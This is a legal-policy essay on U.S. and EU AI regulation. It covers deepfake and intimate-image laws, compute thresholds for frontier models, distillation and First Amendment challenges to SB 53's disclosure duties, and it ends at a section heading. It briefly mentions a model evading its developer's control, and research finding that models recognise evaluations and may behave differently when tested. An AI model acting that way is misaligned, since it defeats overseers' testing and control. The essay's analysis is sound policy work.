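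The different results stem more from the conduct each law covers than from how its drafters treated technology. An intimate-image law protects an identifiable person from a specific injury, whereas AB 2839 covered content that might affect a candidate's prospects. Liability under an intimate-image law depends on whether the speaker knew, or had reason to know, that the person didn't consent, so the speaker doesn't have to predict how voters will react. A flattering image is as unlawful as a humiliating one, so the law doesn't favor a viewpoint. The images also concern private matters, and courts give political speech much stronger protection.

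The states could also show that other remedies failed. Judge Mendez suggested that candidates harmed by a deepfake could use defamation law or respond with the truth. But a woman whose genuine video is online has nothing false to correct, and responding may bring the video more viewers.

AI exposed a gap in these early laws too, although they were technology-neutral. Minnesota's law applied only to images that the victim could reasonably expect to stay private, and a fake nude made from a public photograph involves no such image. The legislature added a separate offense for sexual deepfakes in 2023, in the same act as its election-deepfake law.

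The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers both real and fake intimate images. Its definition of a "digital forgery" mentions AI but also covers images made by "any other computer-generated or technological means", as long as a reasonable viewer couldn't tell the result from a real image. When the person depicted is an adult, the crime also requires lack of consent and either actual harm or an intent to cause it, and it excludes matters of public concern. Similar limits helped the state laws survive court challenges.

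Large parts of the act still go beyond what *Austin* and *Casillas* decided. Because a fake image reveals nothing private, the government must rely more on the victim's dignity and reputation than on her privacy. The act also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, and groups such as EFF warned that platforms would take down lawful material to be safe. Section 230 blocked California's AB 2655, but it doesn't block this duty because Congress can depart from its own statute.

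### What neutral rules cost

Courts take time to adapt old rules. Walters sued in June 2023, and seven months later the case had reached only a preliminary ruling, described in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024). The final judgment took almost two years and came from a trial court, whose reasoning other judges don't have to follow. Settlements slow the process further because they compensate families such as Garcia's without deciding what counts as a "product", so the next family has to argue the question again.

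Similar conduct can lead to different results. A warning label helped OpenAI in Georgia but may help Google less in Illinois, so a developer can't easily tell from these cases what precautions would be enough. A required technical standard would give engineers clearer instructions, although Bennett Moses warns that it can also discourage better designs that don't meet it.

Analogies can mislead people about who is responsible. Crootof and Ard note that the phrase "driverless car" suggests that the accountable person is missing, while "self-driving car" suggests that the vehicle makes its own choices. Both draw attention away from the manufacturer. A court that compares a chatbot to a book or an employee may likewise decide liability before examining how the company built and tested the system. Crootof and Ard consider analogies irreplaceable, but they want judges to state the limits of each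 one and reconsider it as the technology changes.

The most serious weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has, so liability deters very large harms too little. Negligence law encourages a company to take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $10 million. If liability were its only concern, it would refuse to spend $20 million to remove the risk, even though the rest of society would benefit greatly. Insurance could narrow the gap, but a legislature would have to make it compulsory, and an insurer's funds are limited too.

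Bennett Moses lists other conditions in which tort law gives too little incentive for safety, including harm spread across the public, causes that are hard to prove, injuries that appear years later, and standards too vague to guide a designer. Several of these would probably apply to a catastrophe involving an advanced AI model, and compensation would do little for people who had died. In such cases, she thinks licensing, approvals or required standards may be necessary.

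She would still keep tort law alongside them because it applies from the day a company releases a new kind of product, when regulators may not know enough to write a standard. Design choices made at that stage can determine which safety measures are practical later.

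## How frontier-AI laws define the systems they cover

Frontier-AI laws place duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models before harm occurs, to address the very large harms that liability deters too little. California passed the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has since enacted a third, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union already had rules for such models in its AI Act of 2024.

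California, New York and the EU all use a compute threshold to decide which models their laws cover. A model is covered if its developer used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it.

### What each law covers

SB 53 applies to a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a chess program would not count however much computing it used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the total includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and has some duties, with more if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

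New York's original RAISE Act used a different test, requiring both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act now uses California's definition of a frontier model and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, its $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, for models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, a phrase quoted in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

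The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, and its threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to belong to this group. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results, size and number of users.

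In Congress, the most developed proposal with a published text is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill was before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the 10²⁶ threshold and divides developers into three tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes the bill is meant to displace.

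| | Models covered | Developers with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | No separate tier |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

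The Senate may choose another approach. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for models with "the most advanced capabilities". The bill's text had not been published by mid-September, so it is unclear whether it would define those capabilities by a test, a compute threshold or an official's judgment. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used a compute threshold to decide which developers must submit to government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

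### Definitions of catastrophic risk

The American laws define catastrophic risk separately from coverage. In SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
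- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps this structure with small changes. It adds cyber weapons to the first item and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". This wording is easier to apply to a recipe found in a library, but harder for a model that collects a hundred public facts and explains how they fit together. The bill excludes information available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", so a court would have to decide whether scattered facts count as similar to an organized set of instructions.

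The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader than the American one. It includes actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" if the harm can spread widely. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A developer could reasonably wonder whether it includes a model that makes political persuasion cheap, which the American definition clearly does not cover.

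These definitions determine which dangers a covered developer must assess and report, but not which models the American laws cover. Under SB 53, a harmless model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, while one trained with a tenth as many is not, even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen. The statute's success therefore depends heavily on how well training compute predicts dangerous ability.

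### How to calculate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text used for training, usually a little shorter than a word. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

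Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations, which is over every threshold in the table. Halving the parameters brings the total to 6 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold but under California's. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, also falls between those two thresholds. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, the same as Meta's own figure.

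The formula includes only active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. Many large models consist of separate parts and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has a trillion parameters in total but uses 32 billion for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

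Compute also translates roughly into money. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. At those prices, New York's original $100 million test was close to its compute test. If the cost of computing halved, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million, and a law that required both tests would stop covering it. A dollar test becomes narrower as chips improve, unless a legislature or agency adjusts it.

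The total is less certain for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If the 500-billion-parameter model above wrote 12 trillion tokens of attempts after its initial training and then learned from all of them, the learning would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and bring the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. Writing the attempts would take another 1.2 × 10²⁵, at two operations per parameter for each token. If those operations count as training, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The FRONTIER Act's text includes reinforcement learning but does not address whether writing the attempts counts. The EU act's recitals count the generation of synthetic training data, which suggests that writing the attempts should count too.

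Fine-tuning another developer's model raises a similar problem. New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A startup that slightly retrains a very large open model does more than that, and because the compute count includes the original training, a literal reading could make the startup a frontier developer. It makes more sense to count only the compute that the startup itself used. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid most of these disputes by setting a threshold under which a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

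### Why training compute has become a weaker guide to capability

Drafters chose compute because, for several years, using more of it was the most reliable way to make a model better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly known model had reached. Critics doubted early on that compute would remain a reliable measure. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. When Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

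Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first requires 10²⁶ operations requires about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later and falls below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after 27 months. This is less alarming for small developers, because Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the gain depends on scale. A new method may therefore save a lot of computation in a huge training run but little in a small one.

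In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model can acquire much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in 2025 with a model of 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on text from the company's much larger R1 model. A comparison on JD Supra notes that New York's original act covered some distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, while California's SB 53 has no explicit rule for them. New York gave up its rule, which was its best means of covering distilled models, when it adopted California's definition.

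*Reinforcement learning after pre-training.* Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model scored 15.6% on the same competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. DeepSeek put the computing cost of reinforcement learning for R1 at under $300,000, far below a threshold worth $140 million. The laws count this computation, so they will cover more models if developers keep adding to it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its presentation showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training.

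The research group Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model, because it put more effort into post-training. A legal threshold set between those two amounts of compute would regulate the weaker model more heavily.

A model can also do better by using more computation when it runs, either to reason for longer or to try a problem many times. In December 2024, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model at two settings. It scored 75.7% at the cheaper setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The training total was identical, so the extra computation would not count toward any compute threshold in these laws. A customer with a large budget may therefore get a model to show abilities that its developer never paid to test for.

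*Systems of many agents.* Several copies of a model can divide up a task and check each other's work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 60.6% working alone on a test of finding obscure facts online and 78.4% directing a team of copies. The single agent reached 74.9% with better management of its working memory, so part of the gain did not require a team. By the formula above, pre-training K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. SB 53 and the AI Act's compute test apply to one model at a time, so running ten thousand cooperating copies of a model does not change its legal status.

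The state laws also leave a gap for specialized models. A model trained on DNA may raise more concern about biological weapons than a chatbot trained with fifty times as much compute. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The state laws have no equivalent, and their definition of a foundation model probably excludes these models.

Compute is still useful despite this evidence. In most of the examples, a smaller model matched what larger ones had done some months earlier, and a distilled model requires someone to have trained a large one first. The developers with the most compute have usually reached new abilities first. A threshold is therefore better at identifying who will create a new danger than at identifying everyone who will have the same ability two years later. Those who create the danger matter more to a law meant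 to give early warning, but those who gain the ability later matter just as much to a law meant to keep a weapon recipe out of circulation.

### How many models cross the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Only a few, including xAI's Grok 3, were then thought to exceed 10²⁶. These counts are uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to infer it from chips, training time and spending.

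Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. They also expected the number of models added to rise each year. These thresholds may soon cover many ordinary commercial products as well as the few most advanced models they once identified.

Kumar and Manning also modeled a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number for a regulator to supervise. But a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. A model could also stop being covered because someone else trained a larger one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.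 The EU's standard of matching "the most advanced" models has the same flaw.

Growth in the number of covered models is a reason to raise a compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let dangerous abilities appear with less compute. Both could happen at once, yet the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, asks the sponsors to reverse that rule.

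### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software or helping a novice grow a pathogen. If the tests worked well, this would be the most accurate trigger, because it would include dangerous distilled and specialized models and leave out large models without dangerous abilities.

However, the tests are expensive and rarely give a clear yes or no. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A cautious company can act on such a result, but a prosecutor would struggle to use it to show that the model had met a statutory definition.

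A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because better instructions or more computation might have brought the ability out. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. A developer that would prefer not to be regulated has a reason to test less rigorously.

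Timing is a more basic limitation, because a developer can run a full capability test only on a model that already exists. By then, someone could have stolen the model or the company could be using it internally, so a law that requires security during training needs an earlier trigger. A test named in the statute may also become obsolete, as the robocall law's number generator did. If the statute refers only to dangerous capabilities, developers must guess what an official will later decide.

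### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating developers rather than individual models, with the law covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company operates, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses unreleased systems. Those risks don't start or stop when a single training run crosses a threshold. An entity-based law would also cover the distilled models and agent systems of any company above the spending threshold, without a new definition for each.

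Accountants can measure spending fairly cheaply, and a company can't easily hide billions of dollars from its auditors. The main weakness of a rule based on spending is that it would not cover a small developer that produces something dangerous with modest resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize this problem and leave room for model-based rules to supplement theirs. Their approach is more persuasive if the greatest dangers come from the leading companies rather than from cheap copies.

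Revenue is a worse measure than spending because a company with large advertising revenue can train just one modest model, while a well-funded laboratory can build very advanced systems and sell nothing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue met a minimum. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the result the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion and had almost no public output.

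The bill's sponsors removed that minimum from the lowest tier and added spending to the higher ones. These changes fixed only part of the problem, although the Canary Institute post says they fixed it. A "large" developer must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and earns nothing stays in the lowest tier. A developer in that tier must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. If it keeps the model to itself, its main remaining duty is to report serious incidents.

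California and New York measure revenue over the previous calendar year, so if a company's revenue passes $500 million in February, the heavier duties cannot apply until the following January. That is a long delay in an industry where revenue can multiply within months. The FRONTIER Act would instead use a rolling 36-month spending total, updated at the start of each month. It would count spending regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a developer could not avoid coverage by reclassifying the cost of its chips.

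### Letting an agency decide

An agency that can designate a model or company can consider test results, users, security and evidence the legislature never anticipated, rather than relying on a single number. But it needs expert staff and access to private information, and it may act slowly or under political pressure. Companies can also challenge its reasons in court. In 2014, American financial regulators designated the insurer MetLife as a company whose failure could endanger the economy. A federal judge reversed the decision in 2016, partly because the regulators had not considered the cost to MetLife. Most AI models would lose their commercial importance before a two-year challenge ended.

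| Trigger | Accuracy | Cost of applying it | Ease of evasion | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate, and declining | Low | Moderate: a developer can distill, or stop just below the line | High, apart from disputes over what to count |
| Capability tests | Potentially the best | High | Moderate: a developer can test weakly | Low, unless the law names a test |
| Company spending or revenue | Good for large developers, poor for small ones | Low | Difficult for large companies if affiliates count | High |
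| Agency designation | Depends on the agency's knowledge | High | Difficult | Low until the agency decides |

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and should rely on capability tests and other evidence to decide what precautions a developer needs. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, since it has to plan how many chips to rent and how much data to use. Its cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. The calculation costs almost nothing, and the threshold spares nearly every university and startup from having to prove that its work is safe.

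On this view, some of the errors described above are tolerable. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and a filter can't correct that mistake unless the law has another way to cover the model. A developer can also stay below the threshold on purpose. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall under 10²⁶ if trained on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, probably with only a small loss of quality. Few developers would accept even that loss to avoid publishing a safety report, but more might accept it to avoid a ban or a costly license.

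How a law combines its triggers determines whether it more often covers too much or too little. California and New York require a large training run *and* high revenue before the heavier duties apply, so a company that misses either threshold is exempt from them. This protects small businesses but also leaves out well-funded laboratories with no sales. The EU covers a model if it crosses the compute threshold *or* the Commission designates it. Designation can bring in a distilled model below the threshold, and a developer can rebut the presumption that its large model is covered if the model is harmless. The EU can therefore correct both kinds of error, but only if the Commission has the staff and information to notice them.

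An American legislature could combine the tests in a similar way while giving an agency less discretion. The law could cover any developer that crosses a compute threshold or spends more than a set amount on AI, along with any model that is derived from a covered one and retains most of its dangerous abilities. Compute and spending would be easy to check before release. Checking for retained abilities would require testing, but only of models with a known connection to a frontier system. The law would still miss small developers that reached the same abilities independently, and the evidence on algorithms suggests that such developers will become more common.

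## Whether frontier-AI duties would survive a constitutional challenge

A frontier-AI law can define the models it covers well and still fail because of what it makes developers do. Its duties raise different constitutional questions, so a court could block one duty and leave the rest in force:

| Duty | Where it appears | Main constitutional question |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and risk reports | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Is the state forcing the company to speak? |
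| Report safety incidents to the government | SB 53 | Is a report to an agency forced speech, and does it expose trade secrets? |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | Does the law punish an employer for its opinions? |
| Admit outside auditors | A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic | Is the inspection an unreasonable search? |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Licensing proposals and Anthropic's draft | Is a model, or the text it writes, protected speech? |

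Steptoe, a law firm, notes that earlier California proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch", which SB 53 omits.

The closest test case is xAI's suit against AB 2013, the California law that requires AI companies to describe their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) also discusses SB 53 and the RAISE Act but mentions no other suit against an AI law. Large developers have had fairly little reason to challenge SB 53. Several published safety frameworks before California required them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A company can also wait until the attorney general seeks a penalty and then argue that the clause being enforced is unconstitutional. Any forecast therefore depends on rulings about other disclosure laws, most of them from the Ninth Circuit, which would hear a federal appeal over SB 53.

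### Three tests for compelled disclosure

Judges choose among three tests for laws that make a company publish information, and the choice often decides the case.

- *Zauderer review* is the most lenient. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact. Under this test, a commercial disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome.
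- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to most other rules on commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- *Strict scrutiny*, which defeated the election-deepfake laws, is the default for any other law that tells a speaker what to say.

A judge must decide whether the required speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has also included product warnings and contract negotiations because they tell people about the terms of a possible transaction.

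If the speech is commercial, the judge must decide whether it is uncontroversial. This requirement has mattered more since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in pregnancy centers, because they concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit later upheld a warning about cell-phone radiation but rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about whether AI models could cause a catastrophe, so a required label saying that a model might help kill thousands of people would probably fail *Zauderer*'s lenient test.

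Businesses generally want judges to confine *Zauderer* to something like its original facts. The American Enterprise Institute published a commentary calling it "misguided" to apply a rule about lawyers' advertisements to reports on content moderation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) filed a brief against requiring those reports. The California Attorney General (2024) argued that courts should not apply strict scrutiny to commercial disclosures. The District of Columbia and seventeen other states backed California, including New York and Illinois, which later passed their own frontier-AI laws.

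Scholars are less certain. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Goldman (2024) calls the *Zauderer* standard "undertheorized and lightweight", but also sees signs that the Supreme Court was moving toward treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial. Sokhansanj and Arnold think AI transparency laws remain viable if they require disclosure of facts, not judgments.

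### Facts about a company and opinions about risk

The content-moderation case involved AB 587, a 2022 California law for social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. It required them to report twice a year whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. X Corp. sued, and a trial judge applied *Zauderer* because the law only required companies to describe policies they already had.

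The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) held that the reports were not commercial speech and would reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." California called the law a transparency measure. Smith responded with the example of a law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations, which he said would not be commercial speech even though some customers would use the information to choose a platform. The reporting requirement failed strict scrutiny because California could have asked for less, such as a statement of whether a company moderated a category of content at all.

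Smith did not decide whether California could require companies to file their terms of service, list any changes and explain how they enforce the terms. Those requirements did not mention any contentious category of content, and they are the part of AB 587 most like a safety framework.

A few weeks earlier, the same three judges had blocked a report required by California's children's design code, in which online businesses had to assess how their products might expose children to harm and plan how to reduce the risk. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court objected that the requirement made businesses "opine on" the danger of harmful content. The block was still in place in March 2026, when the case returned to the same panel.

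The March ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026) helps states in one respect. NetChoice argued that the whole code was content-based because it covered services likely to attract children. Judge Smith replied that a business could fall under the code because of the number of children who used it, regardless of what it published. A compute threshold has even less to do with content. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that SB 53 triggers strict scrutiny just because it singles out frontier models, and would have to challenge particular duties instead.

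A law that requires only factual disclosures can also be challenged, as xAI's suit over AB 2013 shows. The law requires high-level summaries of training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. Judge Jesus Bernal found that this information was probably commercial speech, since it helps people compare AI models. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really meant to combat bias in training data, because that purpose appeared only in a supporter's testimony and not in the statute.

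Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the case was so far removed from misleading advertisements. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. xAI lost its motion, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided xAI's appeal.

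In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit distinguished fact from opinion more clearly, in a case about two climate laws California passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from suppliers, customers and others they don't control (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report how climate change threatens their finances. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that SB 253 covers 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers 2,675.

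The Ninth Circuit let California collect Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", since investors may learn something about future returns from them. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. It also relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

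SB 261 and the Scope 3 reporting requirement both probably fail strict scrutiny. Scope 3 figures depend on other companies' data or on estimates, and the Ninth Circuit thought they were too weakly linked to investment decisions. SB 261 makes a company predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and explain how climate change should affect its strategy. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

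The climate ruling is preliminary and one of the three judges partly dissented, so a later ruling may differ. The trial judge must also decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. But the ruling's distinction fits AI closely. A developer's statement that it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations resembles a Scope 1 figure, while a statement that the model's risk of contributing to a biological attack is acceptably low resembles an SB 261 report.

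### SB 53 clause by clause

SB 53's simplest disclosure requirement is probably the least vulnerable to a challenge. A frontier developer that releases a new model must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. These are facts about the company's own product that customers might want. The requirement resembles AB 2013's for summaries, and it should survive intermediate scrutiny even if a judge refuses to apply *Zauderer*.

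The safety framework requirement is a closer question. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a document on how it approaches topics including industry standards, mitigations and the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. California would compare the framework to the enforcement descriptions that *X Corp.* left undecided. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the document describes how it runs its business.

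A challenger would answer that the state chose the subject. Even a developer that thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched must explain publicly how it looks for that risk. California could reply that the developer is free to state its view in its framework. A similar reply failed in *X Corp.*, even though companies there were free to have no policy on hate speech.

California would also have to connect the framework to a commercial transaction. Most victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack would never have bought anything from the developer, so the law's public-safety purpose is a poor fit for a doctrine about buyers and sellers. Drawing on the climate ruling, California might answer that investors and businesses that build products on the developer's models have a reason to want the information, because an accident on that scale could ruin the developer.

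This clause could also become harder to defend even if its wording stays the same. AI safety was a fairly technical subject when California passed SB 53 in 2025. If the subject becomes partisan, judges will find it harder to call a statement about catastrophic risk uncontroversial.

California's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks is less prominent but more vulnerable to challenge. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. A list of changes would be factual, but a justification consists of reasons, and *X Corp.* held that a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind" from the policies themselves. A court could strike down the justification requirement and leave the rest in place.

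Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which mix facts with predictions. Suppose a developer has 40 biologists try to plan the production of a pathogen, half of them with the model's help. The number who succeed in each group is a fact about a past test. The conclusion that the model does not materially raise the risk of an attack is a prediction about criminals, other safeguards and future events. A court that followed the climate ruling might require the developer to publish the test result but not the conclusion.

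Another clause requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models only internally. Keeping the summaries from the public may not save the clause, since the Ninth Circuit blocked the assessment requirement in the children's design code even though those reports to the state were also confidential. An assessment is also harder to describe as commercial speech when the developer isn't selling the model. But no other clause gives the state such early warning of danger, which would help the state defend this one if a judge applied strict scrutiny.

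SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework. If a company falsely claims in sales material that it completed its promised tests, that is ordinary commercial deception, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. An executive's prediction in an interview that AI will never threaten anyone is closer to opinion. The law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, so it shouldn't cover most such predictions.

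The duty to implement and comply with the framework regulates conduct, so if a court blocked the duty to publish, California could argue that a developer must still write and follow a framework. According to Smith, the question under state law is whether the legislature would have preferred the remaining part to nothing. The legislature probably would have, although regulators and the public would find it much harder to check compliance with an unpublished document.

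California also lacks a body of studies, like the one it had for emissions, showing how much safety frameworks reduce accidents. This matters because intermediate scrutiny requires a rule to advance the state's interest directly. But a judge might accept expert testimony and experience from other industries instead, because the harms are rare and the laws are new.

These predictions apply mainly to California. An appeal over New York's RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit, which has applied *Zauderer* more broadly, including to a New York City rule that made restaurants post calorie counts. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, the same clause might survive in New York and fail in California.

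### Incident reports, whistleblowers and audits

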